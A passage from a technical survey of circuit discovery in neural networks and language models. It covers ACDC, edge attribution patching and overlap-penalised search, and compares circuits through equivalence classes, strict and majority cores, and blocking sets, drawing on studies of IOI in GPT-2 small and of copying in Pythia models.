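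The sampled search takes less than a third of a second on average. The percentages leave out the 1% to 5% of cases in which the verifier ran out of time. When Hadad and colleagues let the digits' pixels vary five times as much, no sampled circuit held, and the certified circuits grew to an average of 28.8 neurons, almost the whole network.

They tested minimality on 50 images of single digits, using blocking sets of up to three neurons. Some greedy circuits were as small as the lower bound, which proves that no smaller circuit passes. This required checking at most a few thousand groups of neurons per image. But GPT-2 small has 5.7 trillion groups of three edges, and verifiers still work poorly on transformers, the type of network behind language models.

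The guarantees also depend on monotonicity. Hadad and colleagues prove that their test is monotonic if the ablation values cover at least the same region as the inputs, and if activations from different inputs could occur together in the network in any combination. Even the two-copy network violates the second condition, because A and B always have the same value.

### Repeating a heuristic search

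For language models, researchers run approximate methods several times, changing the random seed or the search order. Edge Pruning draws random noise for every edge, so a new seed is enough, while ACDC needs a new order of attention heads. Its default order is by head number, which is arbitrary because the heads in a layer run in parallel. If two heads can substitute for each other, ACDC may delete the one it examines first and then have to keep the other, as in the greedy search with b and c. This would explain why the ACDC circuits that Chen and colleagues found for IOI varied so much.

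Edge attribution patching (EAP) needs much less compute than ACDC, which tests edges one by one. EAP estimates the effect of every edge from two forward passes and one backward pass, then keeps the k highest-scoring edges. It has no seed or order to vary, so Chen and colleagues changed the names in the IOI prompts, for example from John and Mary to Alice and Bob. The task was the same, but the circuits differed, and their average overlap fell as k increased.

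This is weaker evidence of multiple valid circuits than the ACDC result. EAP's circuits performed relatively poorly on IOI, so many of them may not belong to the admissible set. Changing the names also changes the data used to compute the scores, so some of the disagreement could be estimation error. A more basic problem is that EAP estimates an edge's effect from the slope of the output. If b and c are each enough to keep a behaviour going, slightly weakening either one changes nothing, so both can score zero and EAP may drop them both.

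*CircuitKIT* (2026), a software toolkit for circuit discovery, warns that the choice of ablation can reverse the ranking of discovery methods. Candidates from different methods should therefore all face the same final test.

Repeated runs of a circuit search sometimes agree. *Where Animacy Lives in Large Language Models* (2026) searched for circuits that distinguish living from non-living things, using three seeds and different subsets of examples, and the edge overlap between runs was 0.8 to 1.0. This shows that the method is stable, but not that the circuit is unique, since the greedy search on the XOR network is also perfectly stable.

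Runs on a single set of prompts can also miss mechanisms that the model uses for other versions of the task. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026) found circuits for several variants of each task and tested each circuit on the other variants. The circuits transferred faithfully in fewer than half of the pairs of variants. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* cites similar work on IOI, in which the circuits for different sentence templates clustered into families. Circuits found on different prompts belong to different admissible sets until someone tests them all on the same prompts.

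### Penalising overlap

Chen and colleagues also searched for alternatives deliberately. Their method, Overlap-Aware Sheaf Repulsion (OASR), finds one circuit and then searches again with a penalty for reusing that circuit's edges. It extends DiscoGP, a gradient-based method that Yu, Niu and colleagues (2024) introduced in *Functional Faithfulness in the Wild*.

Each edge e has an adjustable number l_e, called its logit. At each training step, the method draws two random numbers U₁ and U₂ between 0 and 1 and computes

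s_e = σ((l_e − log(log U₁ / log U₂)) / τ)

The function σ maps any number into the range from 0 to 1, and the temperature τ controls how sharply it does so. The edge is on if s_e is above 0.5, which happens when l_e exceeds the random term. The probability of this is σ(l_e), so an edge with a logit of 0 is on half the time and an edge with a logit of 3 is on 95% of the time. An on/off switch has no slope for gradient descent to follow, so training uses the slope of s_e instead.

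The search adjusts the logits to minimise

L = L_fidelity + λ_s L_sparsity + λ_c L_complete + λ_o L_overlap

The λ's are weights that the researcher chooses. Yu and colleagues supply the formulas for fidelity and completeness:

- **L_fidelity = −Σₓ log p_C(ŷ | x).** Here ŷ is the full model's answer to prompt x, and p_C is the probability that the circuit assigns to it. The loss is low when the circuit reproduces the model's answers.
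- **L_sparsity = (1/|E|) Σ σ(l_e), summed over all edges E.** This is the expected share of edges that are on.
- **L_complete = −Σₓ Σₖ (1/K) log p_rest(yₖ | x).** Here p_rest is the output of the edges outside the circuit, and y₁ to y_K are the possible answers. The loss is lowest when the rest of the network gives every answer the same probability.
- **L_overlap = (1/|E|) Σ σ(l_e), summed only over the edges in R.** This is the expected number of reused edges, as a share of all edges.

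Each unit of probability on an edge therefore adds λ_s/|E| to the total penalty if the edge is outside R, and (λ_s + λ_o)/|E| if it is in R. The extra λ_o/|E| discourages reuse without forbidding it. After finding {a,b}, such a search should keep a, because nothing passes without it, and replace b with c.

The two IOI circuits mentioned earlier, with an edge overlap of 4.1%, came from OASR. They have 1,158 and 1,289 edges and share 96. Two random selections of the same sizes would share about 46. Chen and colleagues found pairs for other tasks too, and compared them with pairs from DiscoGP runs that differed only in random seed:

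| Task | Accuracy of the OASR pair | Overlap with OASR | Overlap with new seeds only |
|---|---|---|---|
| IOI | 100% / 100% | 4.1% | 18.5% |
| "Herself" or "himself" | 96.0% / 95.3% | 6.2% | 21.0% |
| "Herself" or "themselves" | 98.0% / 91.3% | 5.3% | 21.1% |
| "These eyes" or "these eye" | 100% / 96.2% | 5.8% | 22.8% |
| Six grammar tasks combined | 96.8% / 92.6% | 5.1% | 26.4% |
| Python documentation | 98.9% / 100% | 11.0% | 21.3% |

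On three harder versions of the "these eyes" task, OASR found circuits with overlaps of 6.2% to 7.5%. Two of the second circuits in the table would fail a 95% accuracy threshold, so the penalty reduces accuracy somewhat.

For IOI, the table also makes the penalty look more effective than it usually is, because the 4.1% pair is the least overlapping one that Chen and colleagues found. They list 20 other runs with the penalty and 20 without. The first two circuits overlap by 12.9% with the penalty and 18.5% without it.

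### The subset-sum argument

Chen and colleagues use a rounding argument to prove that low-overlap circuits exist. The argument is a subset-sum problem, in which the task is to find two different groups of numbers with nearly the same total. Here each "number" is a list of one edge's contributions to the measured outputs, with D = Nm entries for N prompts and m outputs per prompt.

Suppose a network has 100 edges, each of which changes one output by at most 1. There are 17.3 trillion possible circuits with ten edges. The effects of a circuit's edges add up to between −10 and 10, so rounding these sums to the nearest 0.1 leaves 201 possible values, with an average of 86 billion circuits per value. Only about 551 million circuits overlap with any given circuit by more than a third. There must therefore be two circuits that overlap by a third or less and whose sums differ by at most 0.1.

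For circuits of s edges out of E, with contributions of at most B and rounding to multiples of δ, a low-overlap pair must exist if

C(E, s) / (⌈2sB/δ⌉ + 1)ᴰ > 1 + V

C(E, s) is the number of circuits, and V is the maximum number that overlap too much with any one of them. Because D is an exponent, measuring a second output in the example raises the number of possible values to 40,401. The average then falls to 428 million circuits, which is below 551 million, so the guarantee no longer holds.

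Turning this into a claim about faithful circuits requires three assumptions. First, the edges' contributions can be summed, which requires ignoring the normalisation layers that rescale activations. Second, the outputs respond nearly linearly to pruning. Third, the full model's top answer leads by some margin γ, and pruning changes each output by less than γ/2. If the lead is 3, for example, changes of less than 1.5 cannot alter the answer.

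The linearity assumption is hard to accept for circuits that leave out 96% of a network's edges. Redundancy also violates it. Removing either b or c alone has no effect, but removing both destroys the behaviour, which adding up the separate effects would not predict.

### Does the penalty manufacture the differences?

An optimiser with 32,491 switches to set and a reward for avoiding R might assemble a circuit that passes the test but plays no part in the model's normal operation. Chen and colleagues' main argument against this is that removing either IOI circuit leaves the rest of the network performing at about chance. It scores 46.2% without the first circuit and 45.8% without the second, while guessing between the two names would give 50%.

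This is weak evidence, because the completeness loss trains the rest of the network to guess. The scores are also odd if the circuits are independent mechanisms. Removing the first circuit leaves 1,193 of the second circuit's 1,289 edges in place, along with about 30,000 others. The second circuit scores 100% alone, but the 93% of it that remains fails in this larger network. Either the 96 shared edges are crucial or the other edges interfere.

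The runs without a penalty are better evidence that the differences exist anyway and that the penalty amplifies them. Runs that differed only in their seed had overlaps of 18.5% to 26.4%, and Edge Pruning went as low as 6.4% on IOI without any penalty. In the two sets of 20 IOI runs, the penalty also made little difference to average accuracy (99.6% with it, 99.95% without), size (929 edges and 987) or the accuracy of the rest of the network (45.9% and 45.6%).

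It is less clear whether these differences matter. Chen and colleagues also found an IOI circuit with three edges and 86.7% accuracy, so many of the edges in a 1,158-edge circuit may be unnecessary. Two circuits that share ten essential edges but each have 1,000 spare edges of their own would overlap by only 0.5%. Pruning each circuit until it is locally minimal would eliminate spare edges that can be removed one at a time, and each pass over a circuit of this size takes only about 1,200 tests.

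Testing circuits on fresh prompts is another safeguard. *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?* (2026) examined 1,680 outputs from four discovery methods on fourteen tasks. It found that when two circuits have the same size and come from the same method, the one with the higher faithfulness score can behave worse on held-out prompts. Running the penalised search on a model with random weights would also help. If the search finds accurate circuits there too, their accuracy comes from the search and not from anything the model has learned.

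### Judging coverage

When enumeration is impossible, the rate of new discoveries gives some idea of how much is missing. Ecologists estimate the chance that the next animal they catch will be a new species from the share of catches whose species has turned up only once (the Good–Turing estimate). The 20 penalised IOI circuits all have different numbers of edges, so each has turned up only once, and the estimated chance that the next circuit will be new is 100%. The twentieth circuit had 141 edges that appeared in none of the first 19, so the search was far from complete at the level of exact edges.

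The estimate is more useful once the circuits are sorted into equivalence classes. If 20 runs fell into five classes, two of which had only one member, the chance that the next run would reveal a new class would be about 2 in 20. But this estimate covers only what the same search would find next, so it leaves out circuits that the search never reaches, such as {v₁} in the greedy search of the XOR network. Running the search on a small network whose circuits are all known, and reporting the share it finds, would help expose such gaps.

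Some claims can cover members that nobody has found. If the test is monotonic and the full network fails without a group of components, every passing circuit must contain at least one of them. Testing the four-component network without a is therefore enough to show that every passing circuit contains a. The inference is invalid if the test is not monotonic. For example, the full XOR network fails without v₁, but the circuit {v₂, v₄} passes without it.

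Chen and colleagues searched for an accurate mixed-task IOI circuit without three particular edges and found none, but this does not prove that none exists. The proportions among the circuits found also do not estimate the proportions in the admissible set, because a search can reach some circuits more easily than others. A report should therefore give the method, the number of runs, what changed between them and how many candidates failed the final test. For example, the unpenalised IOI runs support the claim that 20 seeds gave 20 different circuits with at least 99.7% accuracy, but not the claim that GPT-2 small has 20 circuits for IOI in total.

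## Testing whether different circuits do the same computation

A search that returns 20 different lists of edges may have found fewer than 20 ways of doing the task. Researchers can group the circuits into classes by recording what each one does under a chosen set of conditions and putting those with matching records together. Having the same record is a transitive relation, so these groups are equivalence classes. The number of classes depends heavily on the conditions.

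### From matching outputs to matching internal states

The weakest test compares the circuits' outputs on the prompts used to find them. Equal average accuracy is weak evidence that they do the same computation, because the circuits can fail on different prompts. Identical answers are better evidence, but different rules can produce them. Given "John and Mary went out, John gave a drink to", a circuit that picks the second name and a circuit that picks the name occurring only once both answer "Mary".

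New inputs can distinguish such rules. If the prompt starts with "Mary and John" instead, one circuit outputs "John" and the other still outputs "Mary". A convenient version of this test is cross-condition transfer, which runs each circuit on the prompts used to find the others. But comparing outputs cannot distinguish two procedures that compute the same function by different steps.

To test whether two circuits do the same computation, one has to intervene by setting a component to some value in both and comparing the results. A stricter version takes an internal value from one circuit and inserts it at the corresponding point in the other while that circuit runs on a different input. If the second circuit responds as it would to its own value from the first input, the two values are interchangeable. Both tests require deciding which parts of the circuits correspond, and that decision can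 determine the result.

The XOR network from the previous section, in which v₁ copies x₂, v₂ and v₃ copy x₁, and v₄ and v₅ compute x₁ XOR x₂, makes this concrete. The table gives the output of each of its five minimal circuits:

| Circuit | No intervention | v₂ set to 0 | v₃ set to 0 | Any copy of x₁ set to 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| {v₁} | x₂ | x₂ | x₂ | x₂ |
| {v₂, v₄} | x₂ | x₁ XOR x₂ | x₂ | x₁ XOR x₂ |
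| {v₂, v₅} | x₂ | x₁ XOR x₂ | x₂ | x₁ XOR x₂ |
| {v₃, v₄} | x₂ | x₂ | x₁ XOR x₂ | x₁ XOR x₂ |
| {v₃, v₅} | x₂ | x₂ | x₁ XOR x₂ | x₁ XOR x₂ |

Without interventions, all five rows match, so there is one class. Setting v₂ and v₃ to 0 one at a time gives three classes, and doing the same to v₄ would give five. That division is too fine for someone interested in the algorithm, since {v₂, v₄} and {v₃, v₅} carry out the same steps with duplicate parts. The last column matches components by role instead of by name and gives two classes: {v₁}, which reads the answer directly, and the four pairs, which calculate it.

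Swapping states gives the same two classes if the swapped state is the copy of x₁, which {v₁} does not have. Swapping only the final output makes all five circuits look interchangeable, so a swap close to the output is a weak test of how a circuit reached its answer.

### Circuits for common and rare words

*Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (Alireza Bayat Makou and colleagues, June 2026) is the most detailed comparison of this kind in language models. It tests whether a model uses different circuits for common and rare words on the same task.

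The task is literal copying. A prompt contains five random words, a target word, ten more random words, and then the first five again, and the correct next word is the target. The words don't form meaningful text, so the researchers could change how common they were without changing the task.

They used five models from Pythia, a family of open language models whose training text is public, with between 70 million and 1.4 billion parameters. From counts in that text, they formed four frequency bands of 703 words each, matched for word length. Within a band, the most common word is about 3.5 times as frequent as the rarest. A control condition sampled from all four bands in proportion to frequency. (An even rarer band had only 97 usable words, so they analysed it separately.)

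For each of five models and five conditions, they made three draws of words and prompts and ran ACDC on each draw, which gave 75 circuits. They chose ACDC's cut-off on the control condition, so differences between bands cannot come from tuning the cut-off to each band. In the four larger models, every circuit kept at least 80% of the full model's accuracy on its own band. When any of the 75 circuits was removed, the model answered at most one of 225 test prompts correctly.

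| Model | Edge overlap, same band | Edge overlap, different bands | Accuracy on own condition | Accuracy on other conditions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-70M | 0.795 | 0.763 | 42% | 39% |
| Pythia-160M | 0.589 | 0.557 | 92% | 90% |
| Pythia-410M | 0.446 | 0.430 | 96% | 95% |
| Pythia-1B | 0.478 | 0.465 | 93% | 90% |
| Pythia-1.4B | 0.385 | 0.366 | 88% | 86% |

In Pythia-1.4B, two circuits extracted from different word-frequency bands typically share little more than a third of their combined edges. Circuits from repeated draws within the same band overlap almost as little, so comparing one circuit per band gives little evidence that the model treats rare words differently. Overlap is 0.013 to 0.032 higher for same-band pairs than for different-band pairs. The confidence interval for this difference excludes zero in every model, so word frequency does affect which edges ACDC selects, but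 only slightly.

In the bigger models, circuits for rarer words also tended to be larger. In Pythia-1.4B, circuits averaged 2,567 edges for the rarest of the four bands and 2,024 for the most common. The size differences were not significant after correction for multiple tests.

### Source-level and edge-level evaluation

Accuracy figures like these depend on how the circuit is run. Suppose an attention head u sends its output to v and w, and the circuit contains only the edge from u to v. Edge-level evaluation gives v the normal value and w a value from a corrupted prompt. Source-level evaluation keeps every outgoing edge of any component that has at least one edge in the circuit, so v and w both get the normal value.

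Source-level evaluation can give a poor circuit a high score. In Pythia-1.4B, the edges common to all five conditions score 12.4% at the edge level and 97.4% at the source level, a difference of 85 percentage points. In Pythia-70M, the difference for the shared edges is 22 points. Scores for complete circuits can't be inflated as much, since those from Pythia-1.4B already score 88% at the edge level.

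Tests of sameness can also fail when two circuits have edges leaving the same components. Source-level evaluation then runs exactly the same subnetwork for both, even if they share no edges, so their scores must match. The match is therefore no evidence that the two sets of edges are equivalent. Source-level evaluation can fairly test claims about which components matter, but claims about edges need edge-level evaluation, which Bayat Makou and colleagues used for the accuracies in the table. *Circuit Claims Depend on What Is Extracted and How It Is Compared* (2026) raises a similar concern about the claim that two saved stages of a model's training share a circuit.

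### How well the circuits transfer

On average, a circuit scores 1.6 to 2.9 percentage points higher on its own condition than on the others. This advantage is small but statistically significant in all five models.

Bayat Makou and colleagues also tried to isolate the effect of "band-specific" edges, those selected for only one condition. They added these edges to the ones common to all five conditions and measured the gain in accuracy. Transfer efficiency is the average gain on the other conditions divided by the gain on the edges' own condition. It would be 100% if the edges helped every condition equally, and near 0% if they helped only their own. In Pythia-1.4B, the gain was 73.3 points on the other conditions and 75.6 on the edges' own, an efficiency of 97%. The lowest efficiency was 81%, in Pythia-70M. Adding the same number of random edges raised accuracy by only 1 to 3 points.

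These numbers probably do not isolate the effect of the edges unique to one band. In Pythia-1.4B, the common edges score 12.4%, and adding the 75.6-point gain gives 88.0%, almost exactly the score of the complete circuit. The same is true of the other four models, and of the accuracies on other conditions. This would happen if the researchers had added every edge outside the common core, including edges that two, three or four conditions share. On that reading, the test confirms that whole circuits transfer but adds little about the edges unique to one band. Only 1% to 2% of those edges appear in all three draws, and this instability is better evidence that they are not a specialised mechanism.

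Circuits also transfer better in one direction than the other, which the averages don't show. In Pythia-1.4B, circuits from the two more common bands score 71.7% on the two rarer bands, where the rarer bands' own circuits average 82.9%. Circuits from the rarer bands score 92.1% on the more common bands, slightly better than the 90.7% for those bands' own circuits. Bayat Makou and colleagues attribute this to size, since the circuits for rarer words are larger and contain many of the edges in the others. That seems plausible, but the smaller circuits still can't fully replace the larger ones on rare words.

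A further comparison shows how the classes depend on the pass mark. The researchers extracted a circuit from Pythia-160M on copying prompts with the ten distracting words removed, and compared it with a circuit for standard prompts. The edge overlap was 0.539.

| | Accuracy on short prompts | Accuracy on standard prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Circuit found on short prompts | 82.7% | 80.4% |
| Circuit found on standard prompts | 88.9% | 92.4% |
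| Full model | 88.4% | 98.7% |

If the pass mark is 80% of the full model's accuracy, both circuits pass in both columns and belong to one class. If it is 90%, the short-prompt circuit fails on standard prompts, where it keeps 81%, and there are two classes. Sorting circuits by their pattern of passes and failures avoids the problem of non-transitive tolerances. The pass mark is still arbitrary, so researchers should choose it before they look at the table. Circuits close to the mark also need several draws, because their class may otherwise depend on chance.

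Pass patterns don't show which prompts a circuit gets wrong. In the four larger models, pairs of circuits were both right or both wrong on 78% to 93% of prompts. Two circuits that are each right 90% of the time and make unrelated mistakes would match in this way on 82% of prompts, so high agreement can arise by chance. Cohen's kappa corrects for this, with 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement. It was near zero for circuits from the same band and 0.15 to 0.27 for circuits from different bands. Few of these circuits would share a class if its members had to give the same answer to every prompt.

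### Swapping states between common and rare words

The interchange tests ran in the full model, not in the extracted circuits, so they compare how the model handles the four bands and the control rather than any particular pair of circuits.

For each pair of conditions, Bayat Makou and colleagues ran interchange interventions on 100 pairs of prompts, swapping the model's internal state at the last word. In the four larger models, the output switched to the source prompt's answer at least 94% of the time for every pair of different conditions. Swaps within a condition succeeded about as often, with a difference of at most 0.4 percentage points.

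The method can also give a negative result. Swaps in the earliest layers (0 to 2) never transferred the answer. Swaps worked best late in the network, such as at layer 23 of 24 in Pythia-410M and layer 21 of 24 in Pythia-1.4B.

This late success limits what the test shows, because the state may already contain the answer by that stage. A swap would then move the answer and reveal little about how the model found it, as with swapping final outputs in the XOR network. In the usual account of copying, some attention heads mark each word with the word before it, and later heads use these marks to find what to copy. Swapping the marks between common and rare words would be a more demanding test.

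The researchers did find one difference in processing. They decoded each model's provisional prediction at every layer, and in all five models it settled later for rare words. In Pythia-1.4B, which has 24 layers, the delay was about seven layers. They count this as a difference in timing within one mechanism. That is reasonable if the mechanism is the copying rule, but anyone intervening at a particular layer would need to know about the delay.

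### A control with two known mechanisms

Failing to find a second mechanism is only weak evidence that none exists, unless the tests would detect one. Bayat Makou and colleagues therefore trained ten small transformers on a task with two rules. A cue at the start of each prompt tells the model either to copy the token that followed the query when it appeared earlier, or to ignore the rest of the prompt and answer from a memorised table.

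Seven models learned both rules. Before looking for circuits, the researchers ablated the attention heads and the MLPs in the last three of each model's four layers. In six models, ablating the heads damaged only copying and ablating the MLPs damaged only recall. They ran the circuit comparison on these six:

| Average over the six models | Same rule, different draws | Different rules |
|---|---|---|
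| Edge overlap | 0.789 | 0.211 |
| Accuracy when transferred | About 100% | 58% |

Guessing between the two rules' answers would give 50%. Transfer efficiency across rules was −0.06, so edges specific to one rule did not help with the other. All six models met detection criteria the researchers had set in advance.

The control shows that the method detects a clean separation. It is less informative about partial separation, because the researchers included only models in which attention did one job and MLPs did the other. They excluded the seventh model because its memorised route also used attention. Such mixed cases may be more typical of pretrained models. The control covered extraction, edge overlap and transfer, but not state swapping.

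Another variant gives more direct evidence that copying uses one mechanism. The researchers moved the target to before the first five words, so the model had to copy backwards. Pythia-160M got none of these prompts right. In 94.2% of cases it gave the word after the five words, as it would when copying forwards.

### Subject–verb agreement

The researchers repeated the core tests on a subject-verb agreement task, producing another 75 circuits. The model had to choose between "is" and "are" after phrases such as "the keys near the door", where a noun of the opposite number stands between the subject and the verb. Word frequency again varied by band.

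In the three bands that could be matched for word length, circuits from different bands overlapped about as much as circuits from different draws of the same band. Transfer efficiency was 94% to 99%. Circuits performed 0.2 to 1.9 points better on their own band, but this advantage was significant only in Pythia-410M.

Unlike in the copying task, circuits for rarer words were not systematically larger, and in four of the five models, circuits for common words transferred better to rare words than the reverse. This fits the explanation that size caused the asymmetry in copying. The replication did not include state swaps, so it is stronger evidence for equal performance across bands than for equal internal computation.

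### From "no difference detected" to "same mechanism"

For the copying task, Bayat Makou and colleagues estimate that their transfer test had an 80% chance of detecting an own-band advantage of 1.3 to 2.6 points, depending on the model. The real sensitivity may be lower, because the estimate treats the 15 comparisons per model as independent even though they come from three draws and share circuits.

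The test detected an advantage in all five models. The researchers suggest that the advantage is a by-product of resampling, because it disappears under zero ablation and is not significant under mean ablation. This argument is weak for the three largest models. Zero ablation reduces their circuits to under 1% accuracy, which leaves almost nothing to compare. Under mean ablation, their estimated advantage is larger than under resampling (4.8 to 6.9 points, compared with 1.6 to 2.8), but the data are noisier. The best support for the argument comes from Pythia-160M, which keeps some accuracy under zero ablation and shows no advantage there.

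If a finding is significant under one ablation but not another, that does not show that the ablations disagree, as the researchers point out about the grammatical task. To claim equivalence, one should state in advance the largest difference that would not matter, then show that the whole confidence interval lies below it. With a margin of five points, the average own-band advantage in copying would probably count as negligible, but the 11-point shortfall of Pythia-1.4B's common-word circuits on rarer words would not. Results also vary between studies, and *Explanation Multiplicity* (2026) reports circuits that are not functionally interchangeable.

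Edge-level circuits can also hide differences between positions, because ACDC keeps or removes each edge for the whole prompt. If the model uses an edge at one position for rare words and at another for common words, a circuit with that edge includes it at both positions, and transfer looks perfect. To check for this, the researchers estimated how much each shared edge matters at each position. The resulting profiles were very similar, with an average cosine similarity of 0.978 to 0.990 between bands and 0.981 to 0.995 within them, but the difference between the two averages was statistically reliable in every model. The researchers did not test transfer with circuits that specify positions.

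An edge also carries everything that one component sends to another. Two bands could use different features (directions within the same signal), and a test that keeps or removes the whole edge would not detect the difference. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* cites work by Franco and colleagues that makes this a realistic possibility. In that work, an attention head kept its general role in the IOI task across sentence templates while carrying different internal signals.

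Two circuits can be equivalent in all these respects whether or not the model contains two independent routes. ACDC could return different edges because its output is unstable, because several subgraphs of one mechanism are each sufficient, or because the model has separate pathways. Bayat Makou and colleagues find direct support for instability and for multiple sufficient subgraphs, but say that their results do not establish separate pathways. Testing for separate pathways would require removing several of the circuits, separately and together, and checking whether the behaviour survives until the last one is removed.

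## Reporting what the candidates share

When several different circuits pass, the shortest summary is a list of the components they have in common. The strict core contains the components that appear in every candidate found, and the majority core contains those in most of them. In the four-component network from earlier, where the behaviour needs a and at least one of b and c, the minimal circuits are {a,b} and {a,c}. Their strict core is {a}, which fails on its own. A strict core can therefore fail even when all the candidates pass, so anyone who reports one should test it and give its score.

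The strict core also depends on the number of candidates, since adding a circuit can shrink it but never enlarge it. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, the comparison of circuits for copying common and rare words, an average of 27.2% of the edges in a single draw for Pythia-1.4B appear in all five word-frequency conditions. Only 15.4% appear in every condition of all three draws. A core from five circuits is therefore not directly comparable with a core from 20.

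### Finding the core by single removals

It is sometimes possible to find what all passing circuits share without searching for any of them. If the test is monotonic (adding components never breaks a passing circuit), a component v is in every passing circuit exactly when the full network fails without v. The proof has two halves:

1. Suppose the full network fails without v, but some passing circuit C does not contain v. Adding every other component except v to C gives the full network without v. A passing circuit has then become a failing one, which monotonicity rules out. Every passing circuit must therefore contain v.
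2. Suppose the full network passes without v. Then the network without v is itself a passing circuit, and it does not contain v.

In the four-component network, four removals are enough to show that the intersection is {a}, because only the removal of a breaks the behaviour.

The second half holds even if the test is not monotonic. If a behaviour survives the removal of v, at least one passing circuit lacks v. But that circuit may be almost as large as the network, so if passing circuits must also meet a size limit, v could still be in all of them.

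The first half fails in networks with components that work against the behaviour. *A Circuit for In-Context Learning* (Gao and Gao, 2026) describes an example in language models with three to four billion parameters. The models read sentences paired with invented labels such as "foo" and "bar", then label a new sentence. About two dozen attention heads, which the paper calls brakes, lower the score of whichever label came last. Removing the brakes nearly triples the model's average preference for the right label, but leaves it biased towards the most recent one. Adding brakes to a small circuit could therefore turn a right answer into a wrong one.

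A small example shows how this breaks the proof. Components p and q each add 2 to the score of the right answer, r subtracts 3, and a circuit passes if its total is above zero. The circuits {p} and {q} each pass with a score of 2, and they share no components. The full network also passes, with a score of 1, but removing either p or q lowers the score to −1. Someone testing only single removals would therefore wrongly conclude that every passing circuit contains both.

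### Interchangeable groups and blocking sets

Reporting only {a} for the four-component network omits that the behaviour also needs b or c. The minimal blocking sets, {a} and {b,c}, preserve this information, since removing all of either set leaves no passing circuit. A component is in every passing circuit exactly when it forms a blocking set by itself, so the intersection of the passing circuits lists only the one-member blocking sets. A fuller report would add the larger minimal blocking sets, as in "a, and at least one of b and c".

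The minimal circuits and the minimal blocking sets determine each other. A set B is a blocking set if every passing circuit has a member in B. Every passing circuit contains a minimal one, so B is a blocking set as long as it contains a member of each minimal circuit. If the minimal circuits are {a,b} and {a,c}, the minimal blocking sets are {a}, since a is in both circuits, and {b,c}, which has one member from each.

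Conversely, any group T that has at least one member of every minimal blocking set contains a minimal circuit. If it did not, each minimal circuit would have a member outside T, so the components outside T would form a blocking set. That set would contain a minimal blocking set with no member in T, which is a contradiction. Since every minimal circuit also has a member in every blocking set, the minimal circuits are exactly the groups T from which no component can be removed without missing some minimal blocking set.

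This duality holds even without monotonicity. The XOR network from earlier is not monotonic. Its minimal circuits are {v₁} and the four pairs that combine v₂ or v₃ with v₄ or v₅. Its strict core is empty, but its two minimal blocking sets, {v₁, v₂, v₃} and {v₁, v₄, v₅}, are enough to reconstruct all five circuits. Monotonicity does matter when identifying blocking sets by removing groups from the full network. For example, the full XOR network fails without v₁, although {v₁} is not a blocking set.

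The list of minimal circuits can be much longer or much shorter than the list of minimal blocking sets. If a behaviour needs one component from each of ten interchangeable pairs, there are 1,024 minimal circuits but only ten minimal blocking sets, and the strict core is empty. If it needs either of two separate chains of ten components, there are two minimal circuits and 100 minimal blocking sets. It makes sense to report the shorter list.

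The duality also provides a check on the search. If a search has found {a,b} but missed {a,c}, then {a} and {b} both look like blocking sets. But the network still works when b is removed, so there must be a passing circuit without b, and a new search with b barred would find {a,c}. The missing circuit could be large, so this check is most useful when there is no size limit.

### AND, OR and ADDER gates

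Chen, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models*, describe similar groups as logic gates. Each gate has several senders and one receiver. An AND gate needs all its senders, an OR gate needs any one of them, and an ADDER gate sums their contributions. The table gives their results for a gate whose receiver connects directly to the output:

| Gate | Fewest edges that reproduce its effect | Fewest edges whose removal eliminates its effect | Intervention that finds every edge |
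|---|---|---|---|
| AND | All | Any one | Noising |
| OR | Any one | All | Denoising |
| ADDER | All | All | Either |

The middle columns correspond to minimal circuits and minimal blocking sets, which explains the last column for the AND and OR gates. Noising one edge at a time finds blocking sets with one member, such as each edge of an AND gate, and denoising one edge at a time finds circuits with one member, such as each edge of an OR gate.

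The ADDER row applies when a circuit must reproduce the whole sum. If some loss is allowed, fewer edges may be enough. For example, if three senders contribute equally and a circuit can lose up to 40% of the total, any two senders are enough but one is not. Each pair is then both a minimal circuit and a minimal blocking set, and the strict core is empty.

Most discovery methods rely on noising, so they tend to return only part of an OR gate, or none of it. Chen, Yang and colleagues propose running each method with both noising and denoising. They classify edges that only noising finds as AND, edges that only denoising finds as OR, and edges that both find as ADDER. The two runs need comparable cut-offs, because otherwise some ADDER edges are misclassified as AND or OR. In their experiments on language models, OR gates typically joined backup paths for the same function, while AND gates often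 joined paths with different functions that were all necessary.

Gates inside other gates are harder to find. In the four-component network, b and c form an OR gate, whose output feeds an AND gate along with a. Noising one component at a time reveals only a. Denoising one at a time reveals nothing, because none of a, b and c can switch the behaviour on alone. Finding the OR gate requires removing b and c together, or restoring them one at a time while keeping a on.

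### Two strict cores with opposite results

In the word-frequency study, the strict core consists of the edges that ACDC selected in all five conditions. The table shows how much of the complete circuits' accuracy it keeps:

| Model | Edges in all five conditions | Share of circuit accuracy kept |
|---|---|---|
| Pythia-70M | 73.7% | 71.4% |
| Pythia-160M | 50.7% | 66.9% |
| Pythia-410M | 36.4% | 53.3% |
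| Pythia-1B | 38.9% | 44.7% |
| Pythia-1.4B | 27.2% | 13.7% |

The majority core, which contains the edges found in at least three of the five conditions, closes at least 99% of the accuracy gap between the strict core and the complete circuits in every model above 70M. In the replication on subject–verb agreement, it recovers nearly all of the circuits' accuracy in all five models.

Interchangeable edges would explain the difference. If three searches return {a,b} and two return {a,c}, the strict core is {a}, which fails, but the majority core is {a,b}, which passes. The majority core can also fail. If b had two substitutes and each of the three edges appeared in a third of the results, none would have a majority, and the majority core would be {a} again. For a monotonic test, a core passes only if it includes at least one member of every blocking set, however many searches returned each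 edge.

A strict core can reveal something about the algorithm even if the core cannot run the algorithm itself. In Pythia-1.4B, the strict core contains all 25 heads that attend from the end of the prompt to the word to be copied. Heads that mostly attend to the start of the text, and so do not help with copying, are under-represented in the core of every model. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* also reports that, by the last layer, the strict core gives the right word at least 72% of the probability that the complete circuit gives it. This is surprising because the core keeps only 13.7% of the accuracy in Pythia-1.4B. The probabilities may come from the more lenient source-level evaluation, which would explain the difference.

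The strict core for IOI in GPT-2 small is far smaller and works far better. Chen and colleagues intersected the 20 circuits they found with a penalty on reusing edges. Of the 7,382 edges in these circuits, only 11 (0.15%) appear in all 20. Those 11 edges alone achieve over 90% accuracy.

The two results are not direct opposites, because the tests differ in almost every respect:

| | Copying in Pythia-1.4B | IOI in GPT-2 small |
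|---|---|---|
| Circuits intersected | 5, one per word-frequency condition | 20, all for the same task |
| Values outside the core | From a corrupted prompt | Zero |
| What counts as correct | Right word ranks first in the whole vocabulary | Right name scores above the other name |
| Accuracy from guessing | Almost 0% | 50% |
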